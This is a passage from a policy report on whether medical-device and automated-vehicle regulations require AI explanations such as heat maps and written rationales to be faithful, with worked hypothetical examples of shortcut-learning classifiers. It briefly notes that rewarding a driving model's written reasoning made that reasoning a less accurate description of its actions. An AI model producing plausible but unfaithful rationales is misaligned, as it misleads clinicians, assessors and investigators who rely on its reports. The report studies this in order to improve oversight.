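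**Monitoring after release.** If the second hospital starts using the same markers, its false alarms could jump from about 1% of healthy patients to 30%, and staff could notice within days. Missed cases are discovered much more slowly, because a later diagnosis has to reach whoever runs the monitoring. A fault present from the start may cause no change for monitoring to detect. At the hospital without markers, the classifier raises 13 alarms per 1,000 patients, of whom 12 have pneumonia. Anyone who monitored only the number of alarms would conclude that the classifier was working almost perfectly, even though it missed nine of the 12 cases.

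## What medical device regulators require

Medical device regulators judge a classifier mainly by its measured performance. They also want clinicians to receive information that helps them understand its outputs, which can include an explanation. Regulators pay much less attention to whether the explanation is faithful.

Laws and regulations bind manufacturers, while guidance describes how an agency thinks manufacturers can comply with them. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but doesn't require it. Draft guidance has even less force, but it gives manufacturers an idea of what reviewers are likely to ask.

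### The American test of independent review

Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, one condition is that a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The manufacturer also must not intend the professional to rely primarily on those recommendations.

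Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic from typed symptoms and shows the guideline and the patient facts it used. A doctor can look up the guideline and check whether it fits the patient. If the program also meets the other conditions, it can go on sale without FDA review.

A pneumonia classifier doesn't qualify for this exemption, however good its heat map, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The exclusion makes sense because, although a doctor can compare a recommendation with a guideline, they can't retrace a neural network's calculation from the pixels to "pneumonia".

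For exempt software, the doctor's review replaces the FDA's, so the explanation matters a great deal. If a language model chose the antibiotic first and wrote the rationale afterwards, the doctor might approve a basis that the program never used. The law refers to the basis for the recommendation, which presumably means the real one. But a manufacturer that considers its product exempt doesn't have to send the FDA any evidence that its explanations are faithful.

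### What an American authorisation rests on

Most AI devices reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the older product need not use AI, but the two products must have the same intended use, and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

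A new type of device with moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. The FDA then sets special controls that makers of all later devices of that type must follow. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a recent example, a final order on software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows. The order's special controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

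Another set of special controls covers software that helps radiologists detect and diagnose disease. The manufacturer has to describe the algorithm, measure its accuracy and show that the software improves readers' performance. These controls don't require the manufacturer to test whether the software's marks on an image show what the algorithm used.

The FDA created this category in 2018 when it authorised OsteoDetect, which highlights suspected fractures on wrist X-rays. The manufacturer submitted a study of 1,000 X-rays that compared the algorithm with three hand surgeons on how well it detected fractures and how accurately it located them. In a second study, 24 health-care providers read 200 cases. The highlighting serves a similar purpose to a heat map for the clinician, though it may not be one. The comparison with surgeons tested whether the highlighting was on the fracture, but an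 algorithm could pass that test even if something else in the X-ray had led it to report a fracture.

Studies like the second one, known as reader studies, compare clinicians' performance with and without a device. In the draft guidance, the FDA describes them as typically the primary evidence for devices that support decisions in medical imaging. They measure something that matters to patients, but they can still miss a shortcut. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 X-rays alone and then with the hospital-marker classifier:

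| | Hospital with marker | Hospital without marker | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Correct without the classifier | 120 (80%) | 40 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Correct with the classifier | 132 (88%) | 36 (72%) | 168 (84%) |

The classifier appears to help, although it makes the radiologist less accurate at the second hospital. The FDA recommends that manufacturers also analyse results by clinical site and imaging equipment, which would reveal the difference. But it doesn't expect each subgroup to be large enough for a statistically reliable result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A manufacturer could reasonably say that a fall from 40 correct readings to 36 might be chance.

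A reader study also can't show whether a heat map helped unless one group gets the advice without it.

### Explainability in the 2024 transparency principles

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published principles in *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agencies present them as considerations for good practice, so they are not binding.

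The agencies define a device's "logic" as information about how it reached an output, or the basis for a decision or action. They define explainability as how far that logic can be explained in terms people understand. The first part of the definition of logic describes something close to a faithful explanation, because an invented rationale isn't information about how the device reached its output. But the agencies don't say how to check that the logic a manufacturer supplies is the device's actual logic.

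Under the principles, it is also valuable to provide a device's logic, but only "when this information is available and easily understood". That condition is sensible for a busy clinician, who can't use a list of a million weights, but it leaves out cases where a faithful explanation would be hard to read, such as a classifier that relies on scanner noise. A manufacturer whose faithful heat map looks like scattered dots could omit it, or replace it with a smoother map that is easier for clinicians to understand but describes the classifier less accurately. The principles give no guidance on which choice is better.

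The agencies expect that access to a classifier's logic will help people assess its output critically. They also hope that transparency will foster trust and encourage adoption. These aims conflict when the classifier is unsound, because an explanation that reveals its reliance on the hospital marker should reduce both trust and adoption.

Other parts of the principles are more useful for finding a shortcut. The agencies recommend that manufacturers describe the training and test data, disclose known biases and failure modes, and explain how a hospital can test the device on its own patients. A hospital that doesn't use the marker could discover the pneumonia classifier's poor performance through such a test, without using heat maps.

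### Heat maps in the FDA's draft guidance

The FDA published its draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025 and put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. As of December 2026, the guidance is apparently still a draft.

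The FDA's draft names heat maps as an example of displays that users can turn on or off. It recommends that manufacturers describe who controls such settings, how users can tell which ones are active, and how the settings might affect users' decisions. The effect on decisions is the most relevant here, because heat maps can change which advice clinicians accept. But the manufacturer only has to describe the potential effect, which it could do in one paragraph without measuring anything.

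With optional displays, a hospital may also use a device differently from how it was tested. If the readers in a study worked with the heat map off and a hospital then turns it on for everyone, or the reverse, the study doesn't show how that hospital's clinicians will perform. The FDA wants to know whether each option is set for a patient, a site or a whole hospital network, which at least lets a reviewer notice the problem.

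A manufacturer can show what users will see by submitting a video or sample reports that cover a range of expected outcomes. These would let a reviewer look at some heat maps, but the manufacturer chooses the examples, so they may not be representative.

The recommendations for performance studies are much stricter. The FDA wants manufacturers to set the criteria for success in advance and to hide the test data from the model's developers, so that they can't adjust the model to fit the data. A manufacturer could apply the same precautions to its heat maps.

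Under the draft, the FDA may also want evidence of construct validity for devices that resemble questionnaires and measure something loosely defined. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers propose that it measures. This standard would also suit explanations. It would require a manufacturer that presents a heat map as measuring how much each region influenced the output to test whether it does, for example with a deletion test.

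The FDA (2025) reasonably wants transparency because many models are opaque and can rely on correlations that "may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action". The hospital marker is one such correlation. The draft's appendix on transparency also states that appropriate information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, and elsewhere the FDA cites research in which model cards (short standard summaries of a model) increased users' trust. But more willingness or trust is an improvement only if the device deserves it, and neither finding shows whether people became better at rejecting wrong outputs.

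The FDA warns that disclosing a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A label could accurately state that the pneumonia classifier performs badly at hospitals without the marker, but patients there would still be in danger if staff kept using the classifier.

For most authorisations, the law also requires a public summary. The FDA recommends that the summary cover six subjects, including the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, and the statistical confidence of the predictions. The list omits the rate of disease at each source, which would have exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia data. It also omits how the manufacturer computed or tested an explanation, so a buyer will probably have to ask the manufacturer whether anyone tested a product's heat map for faithfulness.

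### Models that write their explanations

The 2025 draft hardly addresses the questions raised by models that write both a diagnosis and a rationale. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on how to assess their risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the paper raises the possibility of scaling the evidence to a device's risk and describes several ways of testing. The paper doesn't specify how much scrutiny the FDA would expect at each level of risk, or how those levels relate to the three existing device classes. Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027. Until the FDA issues that guidance, manufacturers have little official advice on whether they need to test a written rationale separately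 from the diagnosis.

### The European Union's AI Act

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, software that supplies information for diagnosis generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether a product meets the rules. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need this assessment. Most classifiers that read X-rays would therefore be high-risk. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board published non-binding guidance on how the two laws fit together. It allows manufacturers to combine the paperwork and testing for both.

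Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a manufacturer doesn't have to add an explanation to a product that has none.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to override it and to interpret its output correctly, for example with available interpretation tools. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. This is the most direct reference to over-reliance in any of the binding texts discussed here. But an interpretation tool can itself increase over-reliance, as written explanations did in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, and Article 14 doesn't specify what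 manufacturers should do in that case.

These two articles can reasonably be read as already requiring faithful explanations, though neither sets a test of faithfulness or a minimum score. Nobody can correctly interpret an output with a heat map that misreports what drove that output, so a manufacturer that supplies such a map arguably makes correct interpretation harder. Without a set test, a notified body could accept a usability study in which clinicians found the heat maps clear, which would measure plausibility.

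As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that already covers vehicles, where the duties take effect only through the rules for each sector. As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 don't yet bind device manufacturers on either timetable.

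Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, but it covers few medical classifiers. It applies to decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage but not diagnostic imaging in general. On request, the organisation that used the system, such as a hospital, must give the person a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A triage nurse might answer that the software rated the patient as low priority and that the nurse agreed because the patient's breathing was normal. This answer explains the software's role but not how it reached its rating.

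### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

The European legal text that comes closest to requiring faithfulness comes from a credit case. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

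In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The word "actually" rules out an explanation that is merely convincing. The Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation therefore has to be both accurate and understandable, whereas the 2024 transparency principles allow a manufacturer to leave out the logic if people can't easily understand it.

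The Court suggested that one way to do this is to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the pneumonia classifier gives an X-ray a score of 0.80, but would give it 0.30 without the hospital marker and 0.75 without the opacity in the lung. Anyone with access to the classifier can check these figures by running it again, so they are easier to verify than a heat map. But they can still mislead if the manufacturer reports only some of them. For example, it could truthfully report that the score would have been lower without the opacity, but leave out the marker, which had a much larger effect.

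Under the ruling, a company cannot automatically withhold an explanation because it believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interest in secrecy against the interest in an explanation. A medical device regulator could use a similar arrangement to test a confidential model without publishing it.

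The right to an explanation doesn't cover most diagnoses, because it applies to decisions made solely by automated means, and a clinician usually decides. In an earlier credit case in 2023, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. If clinicians almost always accept a classifier's output, a patient could therefore argue that the classifier made the decision. This would strengthen the patient's claim to a faithful explanation, but a court might not extend the credit cases this far.

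### The UK and the 2026 international draft

The UK's main device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, predates modern AI devices. The MHRA has studied explainability in AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers on problems that existing rules don't address well. The programme's findings can inform future rules, but they don't bind other manufacturers.

Regulators from several countries also work together through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (draft, April 2026) is by its own account neither regulation nor guidance, though individual countries may adopt its ideas.

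The draft borrows a definition of explainability from an American standards agency: "a representation of mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". This is close to faithfulness. The IMDRF adds that explainability includes understanding why decisions are "appropriate and trustworthy in the clinical context". This combines the accuracy of an explanation with the appropriateness of the decisions, which an approver needs to judge separately. An accurate explanation of the hospital-marker classifier would show that its decisions are not appropriate, so under the broader definition it could count as a failure of explainability. A manufacturer could also concentrate on showing that the decisions look appropriate and neglect whether the explanation is accurate.

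The IMDRF advises manufacturers to weigh the benefits of a less explainable model against its risks, and to consider a simpler one where explainability is critical. It adds that less explainable models may need more clinical evaluation "to gain clinician trust for real-world adoption". Testing an opaque model more is sensible, but testing a model less because it comes with explanations is risky. A manufacturer could attach a post-hoc heat map to a black box, call it explainable and plan a smaller evaluation. The explanation would then replace the clinical evidence most likely to reveal a fault. The IMDRF doesn't recommend this, and it is writing about clinicians' trust rather than the evidence for authorisation, but its wording doesn't rule out the practice.

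The IMDRF draft deals better with over-reliance, which it lists first among the risks from the interaction between people and AI. It also lists verification fatigue, de-learning of clinical knowledge and the opposite error of dismissing good advice. It warns that such problems may develop over time and may not show up in testing. A reader study that lasts an afternoon can't show how clinicians' behavior changes after they have seen 5,000 plausible heat maps.

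For monitoring, the IMDRF suggests logging predictions along with any heat maps or lists of top features that the device produced. An investigator could later check whether the maps for wrong outputs looked different from the maps for right ones. This wouldn't test faithfulness, but it would show whether the maps could have helped clinicians catch the errors.

The IMDRF also suggests investigating a device if clinicians often override it. This can reveal a device that clinicians distrust, but it is poor at detecting errors that a persuasive device leads them to accept. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians override 60 of those outputs. If a more convincing explanation reduces those overrides to 20, the number of accepted errors doubles from 40 to 80. The manufacturer sees fewer overrides, which could look like an improvement. Only a later diagnosis or an independent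 review of the cases would reveal the additional accepted errors.

### What the texts assume and what applicants have to show

The main texts differ in legal force and in what they expect of an explanation:

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for advisory software | Binding; excludes image analysis | A professional can review the basis for a recommendation |
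| US special controls for radiology detection and diagnosis software | Binding | Accurate software that improves readers' performance |
| 2024 transparency principles | Not binding | The model's logic, when available and easily understood |
| FDA draft guidance | Not binding; apparently still a draft | A description of optional heat maps and their possible effect on users |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Law, but not yet in force for medical devices | Outputs that users can interpret and override |
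| AI Act, Article 86 | Law, but covers few medical classifiers | An explanation of the system's role in a decision |
| EU data protection law, as interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case | Binding for certain automated decisions | An intelligible account of the procedure actually applied |
| IMDRF draft | Neither regulation nor guidance | Attention to explainability when choosing a model; logs of any explanations |

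Most of these texts are based on the assumption that an explanation helps a person judge an output. That is true only if the explanation is reasonably faithful and the person responds sensibly to it. The experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume a sensible response, and apart from the credit ruling, the texts contain little to establish that the explanation is faithful. An applicant in the United States has to show that the device performs well, or that clinicians perform well with it, but can add a heat map without proving much about the map.

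When a regulator authorises a classifier based on its performance, the authorisation doesn't depend on whether the classifier's heat map is faithful. But clinicians still see the heat map in an authorised product, and they could easily assume that the regulator checked the explanation as well as the accuracy.

A misleading explanation can therefore also do well in a reader study. In the invented study of 100 X-rays near the beginning of this report, for example, the misleading explanation slightly improved accuracy but greatly increased over-reliance.

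Regulators could correct this without a new kind of trial, because reader studies already record what the device advised and what each reader decided. They could ask manufacturers to report the share of wrong outputs that readers accepted, with and without the explanation. If 24 readers each assess 200 cases and the device is wrong on 10% of them, the study includes 480 readings with wrong advice. Those readings come from only 20 cases, so the estimate would be rough, and a manufacturer might need to add cases on which the device is known to fail.

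## What vehicle regulators and safety standards require

No test drive of reasonable length contains every dangerous situation a car might meet, so vehicle regulators increasingly ask the manufacturer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. That evidence can include a heat map or a written explanation, in which case approval may depend on whether the heat map or explanation is faithful.

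### How AMLAS builds a safety case

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component. Their method, developed at the University of York, starts with what the component could do to contribute to an accident. It then has six stages:

1. Give the component its share of the vehicle's safety requirements.
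2. Turn these into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and choose among the candidates.
5. Verify the model on data its developers have not seen.
6. Test it again inside the vehicle.

Each stage adds a piece to a diagram, with a claim at the top, an argument that divides it into smaller claims, and evidence at the bottom.

Hawkins and colleagues adopt a common definition of a safety case, under which it must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". "Compelling" and "comprehensible" describe the case's effect on its reader, and only "valid" concerns whether the evidence supports the conclusion. A safety case, like an explanation, can therefore be plausible but unsound.

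### One branch for a pedestrian detector

In their running example, a car must find any pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. "Correct position" is too vague to test, so the second stage replaces it with numbers. For instance, the detector must place a person within 5 pixels of the true position and identify anyone present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in all the lighting the car will meet and whatever the person's pose. The branch for the accuracy requirement might look like this:

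| Part of the branch | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector identifies people at crossings with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
| Argument | Results on unseen images that cover the operating conditions will hold on the road |
| Evidence about the data | Images from sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting, with consistently placed labels |
| Evidence about the model | Results on images kept from the developers, and a log showing that they were kept |
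| Possible explanation | Heat maps said to show that the detector responds to the person |

Hawkins and colleagues call interpretability a "soft constraint" that may be crucial to whether people accept a component. A developer can include it in the safety case as a safety requirement only by linking it clearly to a safety outcome. Every safety requirement needs at least one verification activity, and for interpretability they suggest generating explanations for experts to evaluate.

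AMLAS gives the example of a system that maps the parts of the retina and then uses the map to diagnose eye disease. To check that clinical staff can interpret the maps, the developer could show them the maps without the diagnoses. A map that is a step in the calculation is more likely to be faithful than a post-hoc heat map, but this check can't distinguish between them because it measures only what the staff understand. AMLAS allows other kinds of verification, so a developer could add a deletion test, but the guidance doesn't suggest it.

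The explanation can also support the accuracy claim, as in the last row of the table. A developer might argue that because the detector responds to people, its results will hold in conditions that the test images barely cover. This use is riskier because the developer is relying on the explanation where there is little test data.

### When the heat map is plausible but untested

Suppose almost everyone in the training images stands on clean white stripes, and the detector has learned to rely partly on the stripes. These invented results treat accuracy as the share of people detected:

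| Crossing markings | People in test images | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,900 | 1,862 (98%) |
| Worn or under snow | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,902 (95.1%) |

The total meets the 0.93 requirement, but an assessor may still ask whether the detector works at worn crossings. The developer could answer with heat maps that highlight every detected person. If the highlighted patches are as coarse as Grad-CAM's, each one covers both the person's feet and the stripes under them. An assessor who finds the maps convincing might blame bad weather for the 60 missed people.

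If the assessor instead treats the maps as untested, there is no evidence that the detector responds to people rather than stripes. The accuracy result still holds, but the argument that extends it to worn crossings fails. The developer then has to restrict the car to crossings with clear markings, improve the detector, or find better evidence. The developer could test the claim directly by erasing the stripes from a few hundred test images and running the detector again.

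Applying AMLAS could have revealed this fault earlier if someone had thought of road markings as a feature, because its data requirements cover the balance of features as well as categories.

The AMLAS diagrams also use a black square, called an assurance claim point, to mark a step that needs its own supporting argument. Hawkins and colleagues put these squares on the data and the training process. A developer could also put one on an explanation such as a heat map, claiming that the method describes this particular model accurately and supporting the claim with a deletion test and results on a deliberately faulty model. If the developer offered no argument or evidence for the claim, the assessor would know to give the map little weight.

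### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and presents the complete safety case. The system, SMIRK, is an open-source demonstrator that runs in a simulator. Its network finds and classifies objects in a single pass over each image.

Even for deliberately minimal driving conditions, the safety case contains all 34 artefacts that AMLAS calls for. Only five of the artefacts in the AMLAS list are results of validation or testing. Twelve are argument templates or completed arguments, and the rest are mostly requirements, descriptions, datasets and logs, along with the model itself.

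None of the artefact types explains an output, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK's models do not actively explain their outputs. They still claim sufficient evidence for the machine-learned component. In their view, the assessor reading the safety argument is the person who has to understand the system. SMIRK also has a monitor that checks for inputs unlike its training data and can give a warning without explaining how the detector works.

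So SMIRK shows that a developer can complete a safety case without explanations, at least for a demonstrator that no regulator had to approve. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian, presumably because a simulated street contains only the objects somebody has modelled. If the detector had learned some quirk in how the simulator draws people, it could pass every test in that simulator, though a heat map might have made somebody suspicious.

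### What explanations can add to the argument

In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue for including explanations because machine-learned systems have no clear specification, written in advance, to check them against. The same is true of driving. An engineer can check a conventional brake controller against its specification, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. An explanation gives reviewers something to compare with their knowledge of the subject.

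Jia and colleagues use the example of a system that advises when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. They checked the inputs that the explanation ranked as important against clinical evidence and included the result in a safety argument. If an input with no known connection to breathing ranked highest, the developer would have a reason to look for a fault in the data. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable for safety assurance but not sufficient on their own.

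This conclusion seems right, but the safety argument has a weak step. Agreement with clinical evidence shows that an explanation is medically sensible, but it is evidence about the model only if the explanation is faithful. Jia and colleagues give reasons for their choice of explanation method but do not test its faithfulness, and they acknowledge that the field has no agreed measures for evaluating explanations. If the model relied on how often nurses took readings, and the explanation method wrongly attributed its output to oxygen levels and breathing rate, the clinical check would pass an unsound model.

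### The road-vehicle standards

Three published standards guide the safety arguments that developers write for automated vehicles. A regulator or customer can ask a developer to follow them, but they are not laws.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a working camera and network fail to recognise a person carrying a large box. According to Borg and colleagues, the standard has the developer test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. Explanations can help the developer find new scenarios to test. An unfaithful explanation would mostly waste time, unless the developer stopped searching because of it.

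ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and includes explainability among the properties that can matter for safety. ISO's general vocabulary for AI defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a system's results in a way people can understand. A merely convincing explanation doesn't meet that definition, because the factors it gives have to be the ones that influenced the result. The developer still has to decide whether a particular system needs explainability and how to demonstrate it.

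UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists subjects the case must address and largely leaves the choice of methods to the developer.

None of the three appears to prescribe a test of faithfulness or a minimum score. Borg and colleagues observe that such standards set high-level requirements and leave each organisation to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is enough. An assessor can reject an untested heat map on the general ground that it doesn't support the claim made for it, but has to notice the problem unaided.

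### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two texts with a shared technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it and is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, can choose to turn into national rules.

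Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest possible adoption date is therefore the end of January 2027.

The rules cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that later hand control back to a person. They don't cover driver assistance, so an emergency brake like SMIRK would come under other rules. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, using a safety case, an audited safety management system, and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

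According to a meeting record published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This flexibility makes explanations more important, because a heat map can persuade an assessor who is weighing an argument but has no effect on the result of a pass/fail braking test.

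The regulation is quite specific about testing. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from a company that sells testing software, quotes a requirement that manufacturers explain how they chose their test scenarios and which measures and targets they used to judge coverage. A comparable rule for explanations would require manufacturers to state which explanation method they used, how they tested it and what score it had to reach. None of the provisions described here requires this.

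The regulators have begun to discuss systems in which one network handles everything from perception to decision. In October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns that these systems' decision-making is opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposed identifying the issues, discussing possible special requirements and then considering amendments. Draft amendments from the second phase of work are due by January 2029. The group's terms call for technology-neutral proposals, which may be hard to reconcile with rules for one kind of network.

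If regulators require self-driving cars to state their reasons, the wording of the rule will matter. A rule that required only clear reasons would encourage manufacturers to produce reasoning that looks good. Nvidia's experiments with Alpamayo-R1 showed that rewarding such reasoning can make it a less accurate description of what the car is about to do.

Another proposal, from the Netherlands, would regulate AI through the manufacturer's organisational processes, such as how it manages data and checks changes, instead of requiring special AI tests for each product. A company could satisfy such a rule with a written procedure for producing explanations, even if nobody had tested whether the explanations were faithful.

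Another UK discussion paper discusses approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell it to several manufacturers. It lists withheld information as a possible problem. A manufacturer that can't run altered inputs through a supplier's network can't test the supplier's explanations.

### The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

The European Union already has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. They supplement performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. UN regulations can also apply, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation (European Commission, 2025). The AI Act adds little for now because its articles on transparency and human oversight don't apply directly to vehicles. The Commission only has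 to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and the Act provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. This gives the company a strong reason to find out why its car crashed, but the Act doesn't require the car to generate explanations of its driving decisions. The government plans to have the full regulatory system running in the second half of 2027.

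In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The government doesn't approve a vehicle before sale, though it can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. No federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The road safety agency, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. Its list of 15 possible chapters for the guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, includes the safety case, testing and data recording, but no chapter on explaining a system's decisions.

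Under self-certification, federal law doesn't require anyone outside the company to look at the evidence before a car goes on sale. The process therefore relies more on the manufacturer's internal reviewers, who could be persuaded by a plausible heat map.

### Recording what happened and explaining why

The UN rules require vehicles to store data about the automated system's performance (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). In May 2026 the drafting group proposed that recorded images should cover the period from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

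Such a record could show that a pedestrian was in view for three seconds and that the car braked only after two, but not why it didn't brake sooner. The detector might have missed the pedestrian, or the planner might not have responded to the detection.

To distinguish these, an investigator can rerun the same software on the recorded inputs, change one of them and see whether the car brakes earlier. Images alone may not be enough to test an explanation this way. The planners that Song and colleagues tested drove mainly from the car's speed, past path and route, so an investigator would also need those inputs and the exact version of the software.

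A car whose driving model writes out its reasoning could also store that text. If the log shows "slowing for the cyclist" half a second before the brakes came on, it proves that the model wrote those words before the car braked, but not that the cyclist, or the sentence, caused the braking. Investigators could mistake the log for a reliable account of why the car braked, because it is time-stamped, easy to read and comes from the car.

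### EASA's explainability objectives

Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has written more about explainability than any of the vehicle regulators. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's early concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for systems in which machine learning assists a person. A 2024 version also covers systems that work with people as part of a team, but neither version is binding.

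EASA separates the explanations that engineers and investigators need from those that pilots and air traffic controllers need during a flight. For engineers and investigators, an applicant identifies who needs an explanation, selects suitable methods and records the data that investigators would need afterwards. For pilots and controllers, the objectives cover whether an explanation is clear, timely and suitably detailed, but an explanation could meet all of these objectives and still be unfaithful.

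One EASA objective comes closer to requiring faithfulness. Under it, the applicant should ensure that an explanation is valid, through measurement or an estimate of its uncertainty, which is better than relying on users' opinions. But EASA doesn't specify a test of faithfulness, and an applicant could take "valid" to mean that the explanation is true of the situation outside the aircraft.

Suppose a landing aid reports "runway ahead" and draws a box around the painted runway markings. The box is in the right place on 495 of 500 recorded approaches. This 99% measures the explanation's correctness, and the applicant could reasonably present it as evidence of validity. To test faithfulness, the applicant would have to erase the markings from the recorded images and run the system again. If the system still reported a runway with the same confidence, it was probably relying on something else,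 such as the approach lights, and might fail at an airfield without them.
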